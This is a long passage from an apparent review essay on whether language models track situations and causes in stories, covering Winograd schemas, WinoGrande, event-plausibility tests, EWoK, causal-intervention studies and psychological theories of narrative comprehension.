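In one item from the boxes task, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. After the glass moves to Box 4, a system can write "Box 6: knife". When a later instruction adds a guitar, the system needs only that line and the new instruction to write "Box 6: knife, guitar". Each line gets a full pass through all the layers, so a long chain of changes no longer has to fit into one pass. Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps also break the text into stretches short enough to preserve the signal that ties a removal to a particular box. The networks should rely on this signal but don't, and it weakens as instructions accumulate.

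Even a little writing may help a model keep track of a situation. Kim and Schuster found that the GPT models were less accurate when they gave the contents of one box than when they listed all seven. For boxes that had changed twice, Code Llama's accuracy rose from 12% to 38% when the worked examples in its prompt listed every box. The lines about the other boxes may have served as notes, although the new format could have helped for other reasons.

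A record like this is a situation model in words. The system updates it step by step, as people update the situation models that psychologists describe, and anyone can read it. A system that keeps one might follow a complicated story without error even if its internal activity never represents more than a small part of the scene. This supports the claim that such systems can follow stories, but it is weaker evidence that predicting text leads a network to model situations, because developers often train their systems to reason in writing by rewarding right answers.

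The record also has gaps, because it contains only the details the system wrote down. Few systems will note which way a character is facing in case it matters later. The system also has to consult the record. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes a game in which a chatbot thinks of a number and answers "higher" or "lower" to a player's guesses. Nothing in the conversation fixes the number, so the chatbot can't work it out from the text when it needs it. Gemini 3 Fast, a Google model, gave answers that no single number could satisfy. Gemini 3 Thinking, which reasons in writing, wrote a number down but then failed to use it. These are single exchanges, and other models may have learned to avoid the problem.

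None of the experiments on internal activity covers a system that reasons at length before it answers. The largest network tested is Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. The newest, Qwen3.6 27B from April 2026, was tested only on single sentences about who did what. The leading systems of 2026 are far more capable, but outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on them because their developers don't release the networks. Greater size nearly eliminated the error with the returning peach between Code Llama and Llama 3.1 70B, but only halved the error with the two pills.

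## Whether models supply the commonsense that a text leaves unsaid

The texts about boxes state every change that matters, so a reader needs almost no knowledge of the world to follow them. Ordinary writers leave out much more. To understand why Rover ran indoors, a reader has to know that rain falls on things outside and apply this to Rover, who is outside at that point in the story. A system could know what usually happens without checking whether it applies to the story. Many tests of commonsense would miss this failure, because what usually happens is also the right answer.

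### Winograd schemas

The best-known test of this kind grew out of an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so it can't explain the difference. Readers have to know that a council has a reason to refuse a permit if it fears violence or if the demonstrators advocate it, but not if the demonstrators merely fear it.

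The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2010 and described it more fully in a 2012 paper with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains the rules for writing them. The two sentences may differ by only a word or two, and both must read naturally. The meanings of the words must not give the answer away, as they do in "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. Simple word association must not give it away either. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast breaks this rule, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

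The pairs guard against many shortcuts. For example, a system that always chose the nearest noun would give the same answer to both sentences, so it would get only one right.

Progress was slow at first, then sped up in 2019. In a 2016 competition with 60 similar pronoun problems, the best of six systems scored 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. People score about 95%.

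Few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus and two of the test's designers, agree that Hofstadter was right.

Some of the sentences broke the rule about association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the writer has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees. Another group of researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These can't explain the high scores by themselves, because a system that solved all 37 by association and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

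Leaked test items may explain more of the models' high scores. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large collection of training text contains 58% of the Winograd sentences, and another about 30%. Scoring each sentence separately also raised scores, because a system could earn credit for one sentence of a pair while missing the other. When researchers corrected for problems like these, existing models' scores fell considerably.

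### WinoGrande and the scores in 2026

WinoGrande, a 2019 set of about 44,000 problems, was meant to be harder than the Winograd Schema Challenge. Paid crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and an algorithm removed many that a machine could solve from superficial cues. People scored 94%, and the best model at the time scored 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (September 2026) reported that the model Jev scored 91.4% on the 1,267 problems that researchers generally use. Small open models scored much lower, at 61% to 71%, in a comparison in *Think Twice* (2026). The best models may have little room left to improve, since Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of the 1,267 problems as faulty, for reasons such as bad grammar or an answer that can be guessed by association.

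They also reworded the remaining problems so that the missing name came at the end. All ten models they tested, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the new versions. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%. Memorisation seemed to explain little of the drop.

A system that used knowledge of the world to find the answer should not lose eight points because a sentence is reordered, but the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities of the words after each name. For the reworded ones, they had to compare the probabilities of the names themselves, which also depend on how common each name is. WinoGrande scores are sensitive to such choices. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original sentences in this study and 84% in its developers' report.

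For *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024), experts replaced the nouns in Winograd sentences with ones more naturally associated with the wrong answer. Models did worse on these sentences, but the experts had looked for nouns that made a model fail, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how often models rely on association in ordinary text.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

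A simpler approach is to leave out the pronoun and test whether a model can distinguish normal events from abnormal ones. In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) used pairs of short sentences, one plausible and one not, and counted a model as correct if it assigned the plausible sentence a higher probability. They tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), excluding any that developers had trained further, for example on human feedback. They also had people rate how plausible each sentence was, and scored the average ratings in the same way.

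| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | Pairs | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop bought the teacher. | 128 | 100% | 93–98% |
| The actor won the award. | The actor won the battle. | 395 | 99% | 86–93% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal. | The criminal is arresting the cop. | 38 | 100% | 79–89% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | The boy tutored the nanny. | 129 | 95% | 74–84% |

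The models were nearly as good as people at rejecting impossible events, such as a laptop buying something. They were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Larger models narrowed the gap, but even MPT, with 30 billion parameters, scored the wrong sentence higher in about one in six pairs like the one about the nanny.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well people do. Each human score pools about twenty or more ratings, so individual mistakes cancel out. For the main set, the researchers also excluded anyone who didn't rate the impossible events as clearly less plausible, which makes a perfect score on those pairs less impressive. But these exclusions don't explain the gap on the unlikely events.

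Kauf and colleagues suggest that models can reject impossible events, such as a laptop buying something, by knowing how verbs work. "Buy" takes a person or an organisation as its subject, and a network can learn this from text without knowing much about laptops. But "tutor" can take a boy as its subject, so knowing the verb doesn't help a model recognise that a boy is unlikely to tutor his nanny. Reporting bias may also make unlikely events harder to recognise, because writers are more likely to mention a boy tutoring his nanny than the reverse.

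A sentence's probability is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows about an event, because it depends on the choice of words. Across pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings correlated at .90, while the models' scores correlated at only .27 to .56. Changing a sentence from active to passive made much less difference, with correlations of at least .79.

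Even the models' success with impossible events depends on the test. Swapping the teacher and the laptop leaves the words the same, so word association doesn't favor either sentence. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, changed a word instead. A car could get a parking ticket from an explorer, however odd that would be, but not from a brake. Brakes are more closely associated with cars than explorers are, and all the models tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance on sentences like these, usually assigning the impossible event a higher probability.

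The models may still have the knowledge. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates probable events from improbable ones, and positions along it matched people's judgements of likelihood well. A model may represent how likely an event is and still produce probabilities that also depend on how well the words go together.

### One sentence in two contexts

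Knowing that nannies usually do the tutoring is knowledge about the world in general. It tells a reader nothing about a particular nanny until a text mentions one. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a test in which general plausibility is no help. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, as in this example:

| Context | "The piano is right of Ali." | "The piano is left of Ali." |
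|---|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. | fits | doesn't fit |
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. | doesn't fit | fits |

If C₁ and C₂ are the contexts and T₁ and T₂ the targets that fit them, a model has to satisfy two conditions:

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each is worth half a point. Pianos are no more often to the right of people than to the left, and any preference for one sentence over the other would be the same in both contexts, so a model can do well only by relating the target to what the context says about Ali.

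The full test has 4,374 items covering 11 kinds of knowledge, and guessing would score 50%. People scored 95%, and the best of 20 open models, Falcon 40B, scored 80%. A program that only compared how closely the words of the context and the target were associated scored 39%, so the better models must have used more than word association.

Models did best on social interactions, such as recognising that someone who is being rude is insulting the other person. They averaged 86% on these, and people scored 100%. On spatial relations, the models averaged 62%, the best scored 75%, and people scored 96%. Some of the spatial items require only knowing that if one thing is to the left of another, the second is to the right of the first. Even the octopus with "left" and "right" swapped could learn this, so a lack of contact with the world doesn't explain why models did poorly on these items. However,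 writers rarely state both halves of such a relation, and the partial view predicts gaps where text offers few clues.

Changing the names and objects in the items, which should make no difference, moved some models' scores by up to seven points. People also made mistakes; for example, many accepted that if a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is now south of him.

All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters. The leading systems of 2026 would probably answer most of these items correctly, especially if they could reason in writing first. The test is therefore better evidence of which knowledge is harder to learn from text than of what current systems lack.

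### How the clue reaches the pronoun

When a model does get a Winograd pair right, the changed word must affect how it interprets the pronoun. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, traced how this happens. One of their 200 pairs was "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". "He" refers to Paul in the first sentence and George in the second.

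The researchers first scored models by pair, giving credit only if a model preferred the right name in both sentences. GPT-4 got 51% of the pairs right, or 67% when it reasoned in writing, while people's preferred answers were right for 94%. The gap was much smaller for single answers, with GPT-4 right on 82% and people on 87%. Different people get different sentences wrong, so their mistakes tend to cancel out when the researchers pool about 20 answers. GPT-4 seems to have made the same mistakes repeatedly.

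Outside researchers can't examine GPT-4's internal activity, so the team studied ALBERT, an older network that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities ALBERT gave to "Paul" and "George" in its place. ALBERT's largest version got both sentences right in only 63 of the 200 pairs, and the main analysis covers most of these.

The experiment is an intervention that swaps activity between the two sentences:

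1. Run the network on the sentence with "successful", and note how strongly it prefers Paul.
2. Run it on the sentence with "available", and record its activity at one word in one layer.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the activity at that word and layer with the recorded activity.
4. Measure how far the preference shifts from Paul towards George.

In the early layers, swapping the activity at the changed word reversed the answer. That effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12, as the clue moved elsewhere. By the middle layers, the clue had reached other parts of the sentence, such as "tried to call" and the comma, and then the two names. The researchers traced this movement to particular attention units. Two copy information from the changed word to the rest of the sentence, others take it to the names, and in the last layer, another links the hidden pronoun to one of the two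 names. Of ALBERT's 64 attention units, 23 had a measurable effect at some point.

Any pronoun might follow this route, whether or not resolving it takes commonsense. The team therefore made versions that grammar alone could settle, such as "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", where "weren't" requires "they" and the word after it is hidden. In these versions, information passed more directly from the verb to the hidden pronoun, and less of it went through the rest of the sentence. In another control, the team swapped activity between sentences ending in words with the same meaning, such as "available" and "accessible". The swap had no significant effect, as one would expect if the activity carried meaning and not just a particular word.

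### Whether this is a situation model

The paper's title describes its findings as "implicit situation models", but in the text Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that ALBERT might be relying on which words go together, as someone told only that "it was tasty" would choose a pie over a boat. They checked for the simplest form of this by comparing the network's starting representations of the changed word and the two names. That method solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs, so it can't account for most of ALBERT's right answers. A subtler association could still explain some of them. "Tried" often occurs with "successful" and "call" with "available", and the network might connect each to the right name without representing a telephone call.

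The study shows that the clue affects the pronoun partly through the words describing the event. This is more than a link between the clue and the pronoun, but much less than a representation of the situation. The term "situation model" would be better justified if the same activity affected several answers, but the team measured only the pronoun. In another of the team's sentences, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until it is empty. "It" refers to the bottle, but if "empty" is changed to "full", it refers to the cup. One could swap the network's activity between the two versions and then ask whether any water is left in the bottle. If that answer changed along with the pronoun, the network would be using the clue to work out what had happened, and not only to interpret the pronoun.

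### When the story overrides the usual

In nearly all of these tests, the world works as it normally does. For example, the councilmen in Winograd's sentence behave like typical councilmen. Suppose a story had said earlier that the councilmen wanted a riot so they could call in the army, and that the demonstrators feared a riot and had promised to keep order. If the councilmen then refused the demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", "they" would refer to the demonstrators. A system that relied on how councils usually behave would get Winograd's original sentence right and this one wrong.

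Psychologists have tested how people process stories that contradict what is usually true. In an experiment by Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum (2006), Dutch readers were given a story about a peanut that danced, smiled and sang about a girl he had just met. It ended by saying either that the peanut was salted or that he was in love. The N400, a brain response that is larger when a word is harder to process in its context, was larger for "salted" than for "in love". Many psychologists concluded that readers had built a situation model in which this peanut was a sort of person.

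Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, gave the 60 original stories to six Dutch language models. Without the story, all six assigned higher probability to words like "salted" than to words like "in love". With the story, two versions of GPT-2 favored words like "in love", which people also found less surprising, and the other four showed no clear preference. A few sentences of context therefore removed the preference for words like "salted" in four models and reversed it in two.

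But a much cruder method did the same. The researchers took lists of numbers that represent each word by the words it tends to appear near, averaged the lists for all the words before the last one, and measured which ending was closer to that average. The romantic ending was closer with two of the three sets of lists they tried. This method ignores word order and can't represent a peanut that has feelings. It succeeds because "singing", "crazy" and "cute" are closer to "in love" than to "salted". The peanut stories therefore can't show that a language model has a situation model, and their evidence that people use one here is weaker than psychologists had thought.

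A story could separate the two explanations if its words suggested one ending and its situation required the other. For example, a woman could dream about a peanut singing to a girl he loves, then wake up, go to the kitchen and open a packet of nuts. The peanut she takes out is probably salted, although most of the words so far have been about love. A system that passed many such items would have to keep what happened in the dream separate from what is happening in the kitchen.

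In the stories about Sophia's tidying, models relied on the text over what is usual, but they didn't have to infer anything from the odd fact that a volcano was in a drawer. The peanut story requires more inference because it never says that the peanut can fall in love. A reader has to work that out by combining an unusual fact about this peanut with ordinary knowledge about people who sing about someone they have just met.

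## Whether models work out the causes of events in a particular story

To explain why something happened in a story, a reader needs to know what generally causes what and to check which of the possible causes applied in that story. When a coat left on a heater catches fire, the heater is usually the cause, but in a particular story a spark from the fireplace may have set it alight. A system that always gave the usual cause would get that story wrong.

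### A network of causes

Psychologists who study reading often use a counterfactual test to define causes within a story. One event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In 1985 Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek used this test to represent stories as networks. Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, give two further conditions. A cause can't come after its effect, and it must still be in force when the effect occurs. For instance, a goal explains a character's actions only while the character still has it.

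Here is a story with six events:

1. Ines lent her umbrella to a neighbour.
2. Rain soaked her coat on the way home.
3. She wanted the coat dry by evening.
4. She turned the heater up high.
5. She draped the coat over it.
6. The coat caught fire.

| Link | Counterfactual test | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | With her umbrella, she would have kept the coat dry. | Enabling |
| 2 → 3 | If the coat had stayed dry, she would have had no wish to dry it. | Psychological |
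| 3 → 4 | Without that wish, she would have left the heater alone. | Motivational |
| 3 → 5 | Without that wish, she would have hung the coat on its hook. | Motivational |
| 4 → 6 | On a low setting, the heater would not have set fire to the coat. | Physical |
| 5 → 6 | On its hook, the coat would not have caught fire. | Physical |

A psychological link connects an event to a character's inner reaction, and a motivational link connects a goal to an attempt to reach it. An enabling link connects an event to something it made possible but was not enough to cause on its own. Earlier theories treated a story as a chain in which each event had at most one cause and one consequence. A chain could not show that Ines's wish led her to do two things, or that the fire depended on both. Lorch's *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* compared the chain with a network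 by testing how quickly people recognised events from short stories, and the results favoured the network.

The counterfactual test identifies everything an outcome depended on, which is more than people usually mean by its cause. If Ines had kept her umbrella, the coat would not have burned, but few people would say that lending it caused the fire. Asking why one thing happened rather than another, as in the causal chain for Rover, narrows the answer. The test can also miss a cause. Suppose the high setting burned the coat, but a faulty wire would have set it alight a minute later anyway. The coat would then have burned even on a low setting, so the test would not identify the high setting as a cause.

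People remember events with many causal links more often and more quickly than events with few. They also rate them as more important and include them in summaries more often. Ines's wish has three links and the loan of the umbrella has one, so readers should be more likely to recall the wish. According to *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023), Trabasso and Linda Sperry found that the number of causal links predicted recall better than anything else they examined. Cevasco and van den Broek cite a 1982 study in which students recalled the same events more often when they were part of the causal chain than when they caused nothing further, which suggests that people don't remember well-connected events just because those events are more striking.

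*Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events* reports a similar effect of causal links on memory for films. However, the people who judged the links often disagreed. Their scores for how causally central each event was correlated at only .34 on average. A test that uses one person's judgments of the links as the answer key for AI systems will therefore mark some reasonable answers wrong.

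### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what tends to go together, such as whether homes with the heater on high have more fires. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, for example by turning a heater up. A counterfactual question starts from what did happen and asks what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether the coat that burned would still have burned with the heater on low. Asking what caused an event in a story is a counterfactual question.

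Questions at the three levels can have three different answers, even about the same facts. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person, probably because both depend on wealth. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, reduce this to a toy model with three fair coins for each country, called here wealth, taste and science. A country eats a lot of chocolate if its wealth and taste coins both land heads, and wins many prizes if its wealth and science coins both do.

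- **Association:** P(prizes | chocolate) = 1/2. If a country eats a lot of chocolate, its wealth coin must have come up heads, so only the science coin is in doubt.
- **Intervention:** P(prizes | do(chocolate)) = 1/4. The "do" means that someone makes the country eat a lot of chocolate. This tells us nothing about its wealth, so two coins are in doubt.
- **Counterfactual:** Take a country that eats a lot of chocolate and wins many prizes. The probability that it would still have won them if it had eaten little is 1, because its wealth and science coins both came up heads and chocolate affects neither.

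Someone who saw only the figures for chocolate and prizes could work out the first answer but not the others. In general, no number of observations can settle what an intervention would do without some assumptions about causes. Lange and Kording (2025) conclude in *Causality in the human niche* that making AI systems larger is not enough to give them causal knowledge. In one of their examples, the students who spend the least time on problem sets get the best grades, but no quantity of such records would show whether a struggling student should work less.

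### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues argue that a language model can learn about causes even though it learns only by observing text, because text contains statements about causes as well as descriptions of events. For example, scientists established by measurement that air gets colder with altitude, and encyclopedias now include this fact. A model that has learned to predict such sentences can answer a question about altitude and temperature without inferring anything from measurements. They conjecture that models give right causal answers only by repeating causal facts from their training text, and call such models "causal parrots". They acknowledge that people also mostly recall such facts rather than look at data.

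The word "only" makes the conjecture testable. In one task, the researchers stated two causal links and asked whether a third followed. Some items were about rising temperatures, melting poles and rising seas, sometimes with "people walking faster" replacing one of these. Others used invented words such as "quab" and "blaong", which have no causal facts to repeat. GPT-3 got none of the six items with invented words right, and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 made two errors on the 15 items, both on items with at least some real words. When the researchers gave GPT-4 worked examples, it made no errors, apparently because it stopped using outside knowledge.

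Someone who guessed yes or no would get all six right about once in 64 attempts, so this is a small test, but it still counts against the conjecture. A reader needs to combine causal facts to follow Ines's story, and "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z" is a rule for combining them. The result would count even if GPT-4 had picked up that pattern from its training text, as a defender could say.

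Emre Kıcıman and colleagues came to a more favourable view of language models in 2023. According to *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026), Kıcıman's team gave models the names of two things, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which caused the other. The models did better than the best earlier methods. Zečević and colleagues replied that a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model understands causes. They also questioned the test's list of 108 pairs, whose makers don't guarantee the answers. One pair is the week in which someone took a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk.

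Both sides can accept that the models were recalling what they had read, and much of the dispute is about whether that counts as causal reasoning. This question matters less for stories, because human readers also use general causal knowledge when they read.

Prasad and colleagues prevented recall altogether. They took pairs of event sequences, such as the alarms from two devices in a network, and replaced the events with random symbols. Then they used a language model's probabilities to calculate a score for each causal direction:

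S(X → Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y | X)

The score for each direction is the surprisal of the first sequence plus that of the second after the model has seen the first. The method selects the direction with the lower score. On several datasets, it identified the direction better than standard statistical methods.

If the model's probabilities were consistent, the two directions would get equal scores, since both would measure the surprisal of the same pair. The method must therefore depend on the model predicting one order better than the other. So a model's predictions can contain a clue to causal direction even when there is nothing to recall, although here the researchers' formula derived the direction from that clue. The method also assumes that one sequence caused the other, whereas a reader of a story has to work out whether one event caused another.

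### A cake without decorations

Researchers can test whether a model connects an event to an earlier one by changing the earlier event and seeing how the model reacts to the later one. In *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2024) did this with 21 stories about everyday activities. In one, Anne bakes a cake and adds star-shaped sprinkles. Earlier in the story, she gets out the cake decorations in one version and realises that she has none in another, while a third version doesn't mention decorations. The two events are about 70 words apart on average.

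The researchers had 251 people read three stories each, a passage at a time, and measured how long they spent on the passage with the later event. They also measured the surprisal that 20 language models assigned to the words for that event. The table gives approximate changes, calculated from their statistical estimates, for people and for the model with the strongest reaction, a version of GPT-3.5:

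| | Earlier event stated | Denied | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reading time | baseline | 23% longer | no significant difference |
| GPT-3.5's surprisal | baseline | 80% higher | 68% higher |
| People's confidence that the earlier event happened (0 to 7) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

People slowed down when the later event conflicted with the earlier one. Eight of the models also gave the later event a significantly lower probability in those cases. All eight had at least 6.7 billion parameters, and they included versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot. GPT-2 showed no such effect at any size. Hong and colleagues note that only the GPT-3.5 version's result would remain significant under a stricter statistical standard, though the eight models also responded to contradictions in a larger set of stories.

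Word association does not easily explain this response, because "cake decorations" appears in both versions. If anything, the phrase should make sprinkles more expected even when Anne has no decorations. The strongest models must have processed the negation and connected it with the sprinkles.

When the story left out the earlier event, people read about the later one as quickly as if the story had stated the earlier one. None of the eight models showed this pattern. They rated the later event much less likely when the earlier one was left out than when it was stated, and not significantly more likely than when it was denied. One GPT-3 model even rated the later event less likely when the earlier one was left out than when it was denied, probably because the denial mentioned decorations.

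Hong and colleagues conclude that the models make too little use of scripts. Even an ideal predictor would produce part of this result. Many cakes have no decorations, so star-shaped sprinkles are harder to predict, and should have higher surprisal, when nobody has mentioned decorations than when Anne gets them out. But an ideal predictor would give the sprinkles even higher surprisal when Anne has no decorations, and the models didn't reliably show that difference. With only 21 stories, the study could have missed a small difference.

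The human result is also ambiguous. Readers may have read the mention of sprinkles quickly because nothing in the story conflicted with it, without inferring that Anne had fetched decorations. When the researchers asked afterwards, people were noticeably less confident that she had fetched them if the story left this out than if it said so. They were also less confident that she had added the sprinkles, although every version of the story states this.

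A follow-up checked whether the models had missed the denial. When asked whether decorations were available to Anne, a later GPT-3.5 model answered correctly more than 90% of the time, both just after the denial and just before the story mentioned sprinkles. A GPT-3 model often got denials wrong. At least one model could therefore identify that the decorations were missing, but it is harder to tell whether its predictions took full account of this, because the main experiment used an earlier version that OpenAI had since withdrawn.

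### "Washed" and "was washing"

Changing the form of one verb can make an event a more likely cause of a later one. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, used 16 stories from earlier research on human readers. In one, Rob and Alisha are doing their chores, and Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes. Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. Suddenly there is a loud noise. If Rob was washing the dishes, he may still be at the sink and may have dropped a plate. If he washed them, he has probably finished, and the vase becomes a more likely cause.

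General knowledge about dishes and noise applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why a reader's answer changes. Seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1 with up to 70 billion parameters, answered an open question about the cause. On average, they named the first event as the cause about 35% of the time when it was ongoing and 17% when it was complete. People's answers shift in the same direction, though most of the models named an ongoing event less often than people do. The larger models came closer to people's answers.

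The size of the shift is uncertain. Another language model scored the answers, with instructions to reject any that described the action as finished. An answer such as "One of the plates Rob had washed fell over" might therefore not have counted, though it is a good explanation. About a third of people named the first event even when it was complete.

Another experiment suggests that the models had a poor grasp of what the verb form implies. After reading that Lena "was running" down the stairs, they had to judge short phrases about where she was:

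| Verb form | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ran" | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| "ran" | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| "was running" | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| "was running" | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models usually treated the action as complete whichever verb form the story used. The expected answers are debatable, since someone who was running downstairs has probably arrived a few sentences later, and many people also gave the unexpected answer. Even so, if a model treats Lena as having arrived, it is unlikely to be picking Rob's dishwashing as the cause because it represents him as still at the sink. The researchers suggest that the models may instead react to "was washing" because stories usually report such actions in the simple past. The unusual verb form could draw a model's attention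 to the event even if the model doesn't represent it as unfinished.

### Stories told backwards or against common belief

Writers usually mention causes before effects, so a system could often find the cause by choosing whichever event is mentioned first. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested this with stories in which each event caused the next. They had a language model write some of the stories in causal order and others in reverse. A reversed story might begin with a charity fundraiser made possible by a successful wine tasting, then explain that an art exhibition had led to the tasting. The wording still states every causal link, and in a check of 100 stories, team members who hadn't seen the intended order recovered it 98% of the time.

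GPT-4o answered questions about causes very well when the stories told events in the order they happened. It did much worse when the stories told them in reverse, and worse still as the number of events grew. Telling it to reason step by step made little difference.

The team also wrote stories whose causes went against common belief. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which in turn improves her thinking. GPT-4o often denied that the job had led to her happiness, although it had in this story. For a further test, the researchers used causal claims from the web. They compared pairs of events whose link fitted the model's general knowledge with pairs whose link did not:

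| Text and type of link | Direct question | With step-by-step reasoning | From the model's own causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, expected link | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, unexpected link | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web, expected link | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, unexpected link | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model arranged all the events in a causal chain, and the researchers took the answer from the chain. This nearly removed the gap and also helped with the reversed stories. But when the researchers gave the model both its chain and the original story, the improvement on reversed stories disappeared. The model could extract the order of causes from the text, but when it answered directly, it relied on the order in which the story mentioned events or on what usually happens. This fits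 the partial view, on which a system can have information that its answers don't use.

The chain may make the task look easier than it is, because every event in a chain counts as a cause of everything after it, so the format supplies the indirect links. Many of the web texts also combined general claims from different pages instead of telling a story about particular events. One led in several steps from the erosion of a stream's banks to higher prices. A careful reader could accept each step and still doubt that erosion raises prices, or could take the question to be about the world in general, so some of the model's "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. The story about the stressful job is a fairer test, because it says what happened to one woman.

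GPT-4o and the other models in the study date from 2024. The leading systems of 2026 write out much longer reasoning before they answer and may list the causes in a story without being told to, which would probably remove many of these errors. Evidence from smaller models is mixed. When Hossain and colleagues asked open models to reason step by step before filling a gap in a story, the average grade rose by only 0.6%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on written reasoning scored 3.86 out of five, while Meta's version scored 3.65. But an 8-billion-parameter model with similar training scored 3.82, lower than Meta's version at 3.93. The grades also cover style and consistency, so they are weak evidence of how well models work out causes.

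### Separating the story's causes from the usual ones

A story with ordinary causes in their ordinary order can't show whether a system worked them out. In 14 of the 15 pairs of events in Ines's story, the later event depended on the earlier one, directly or through other events. In the remaining pair, she would have draped the coat over the heater even if she hadn't turned the heater up. A system that always answered that the later event depended on the earlier one would score 93%.

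Reversing the order of mention prevents that shortcut, but a system could still rely on recall. If a story mentioned the fire before the heater, the system could still name the heater as the cause because heaters often start fires. Invented words make recall useless, but they also remove the general knowledge readers are supposed to apply, so they test logic more than reading. Leaving out a cause tests whether a system can supply the usual one. The most informative designs keep the question the same and change the story so that the right answer changes, as Hong and colleagues did with the decorations and de Langis and colleagues did with the verb.

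Ines's story could become such a test. Suppose a power cut turns off the heater before she drapes the coat over it, and a spark from the fireplace then lands on the coat. The first question is whether the coat would have caught fire if she had left the heater on low. It would have in this version, but not in the original. The second question is whether it would have caught fire if she had hung it on its hook, away from the fireplace. It would not have in either version. A system should get credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both versions.

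A system might still pass by blaming the spark whenever a story mentions one. A third version of the story could check for this by keeping the power cut and the spark but having the electricity come back within a minute and the spark land harmlessly on the stone hearth. The heater is then the cause again, and a system that had only reacted to the new words would give the wrong answer.

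## Whether models react to stories as human readers do

Testers can mark a model's answer to a question like what set fire to Ines's coat, because the question has a right answer. Researchers can also compare how people and models react as a story unfolds: which sentences surprise them, whether they notice a contradiction, and where they think one event ends and the next begins. A model that reacted as people do throughout a story might well be following the situation as they do. But the comparison is only useful if we know how closely people follow the situation, and psychologists disagree about that.

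### How much people infer

In 1992 Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed the minimalist hypothesis, which holds that readers automatically make only the inferences that easily available information supports and those they need to connect neighbouring statements. They may infer much more, but only if their purpose requires it. In *Establishing global coherence*, Tapiero explains that, under this hypothesis, readers of longer texts look for wider connections only when they can't make sense of a clause from the text near it.

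Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, argued instead that readers search for meaning by trying to build a representation that serves their goals, holds together across the whole text and explains why things happen. According to Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019), the theory predicts that readers infer causes and characters' overall goals, which explain the action, but not consequences or the smaller steps of a plan.

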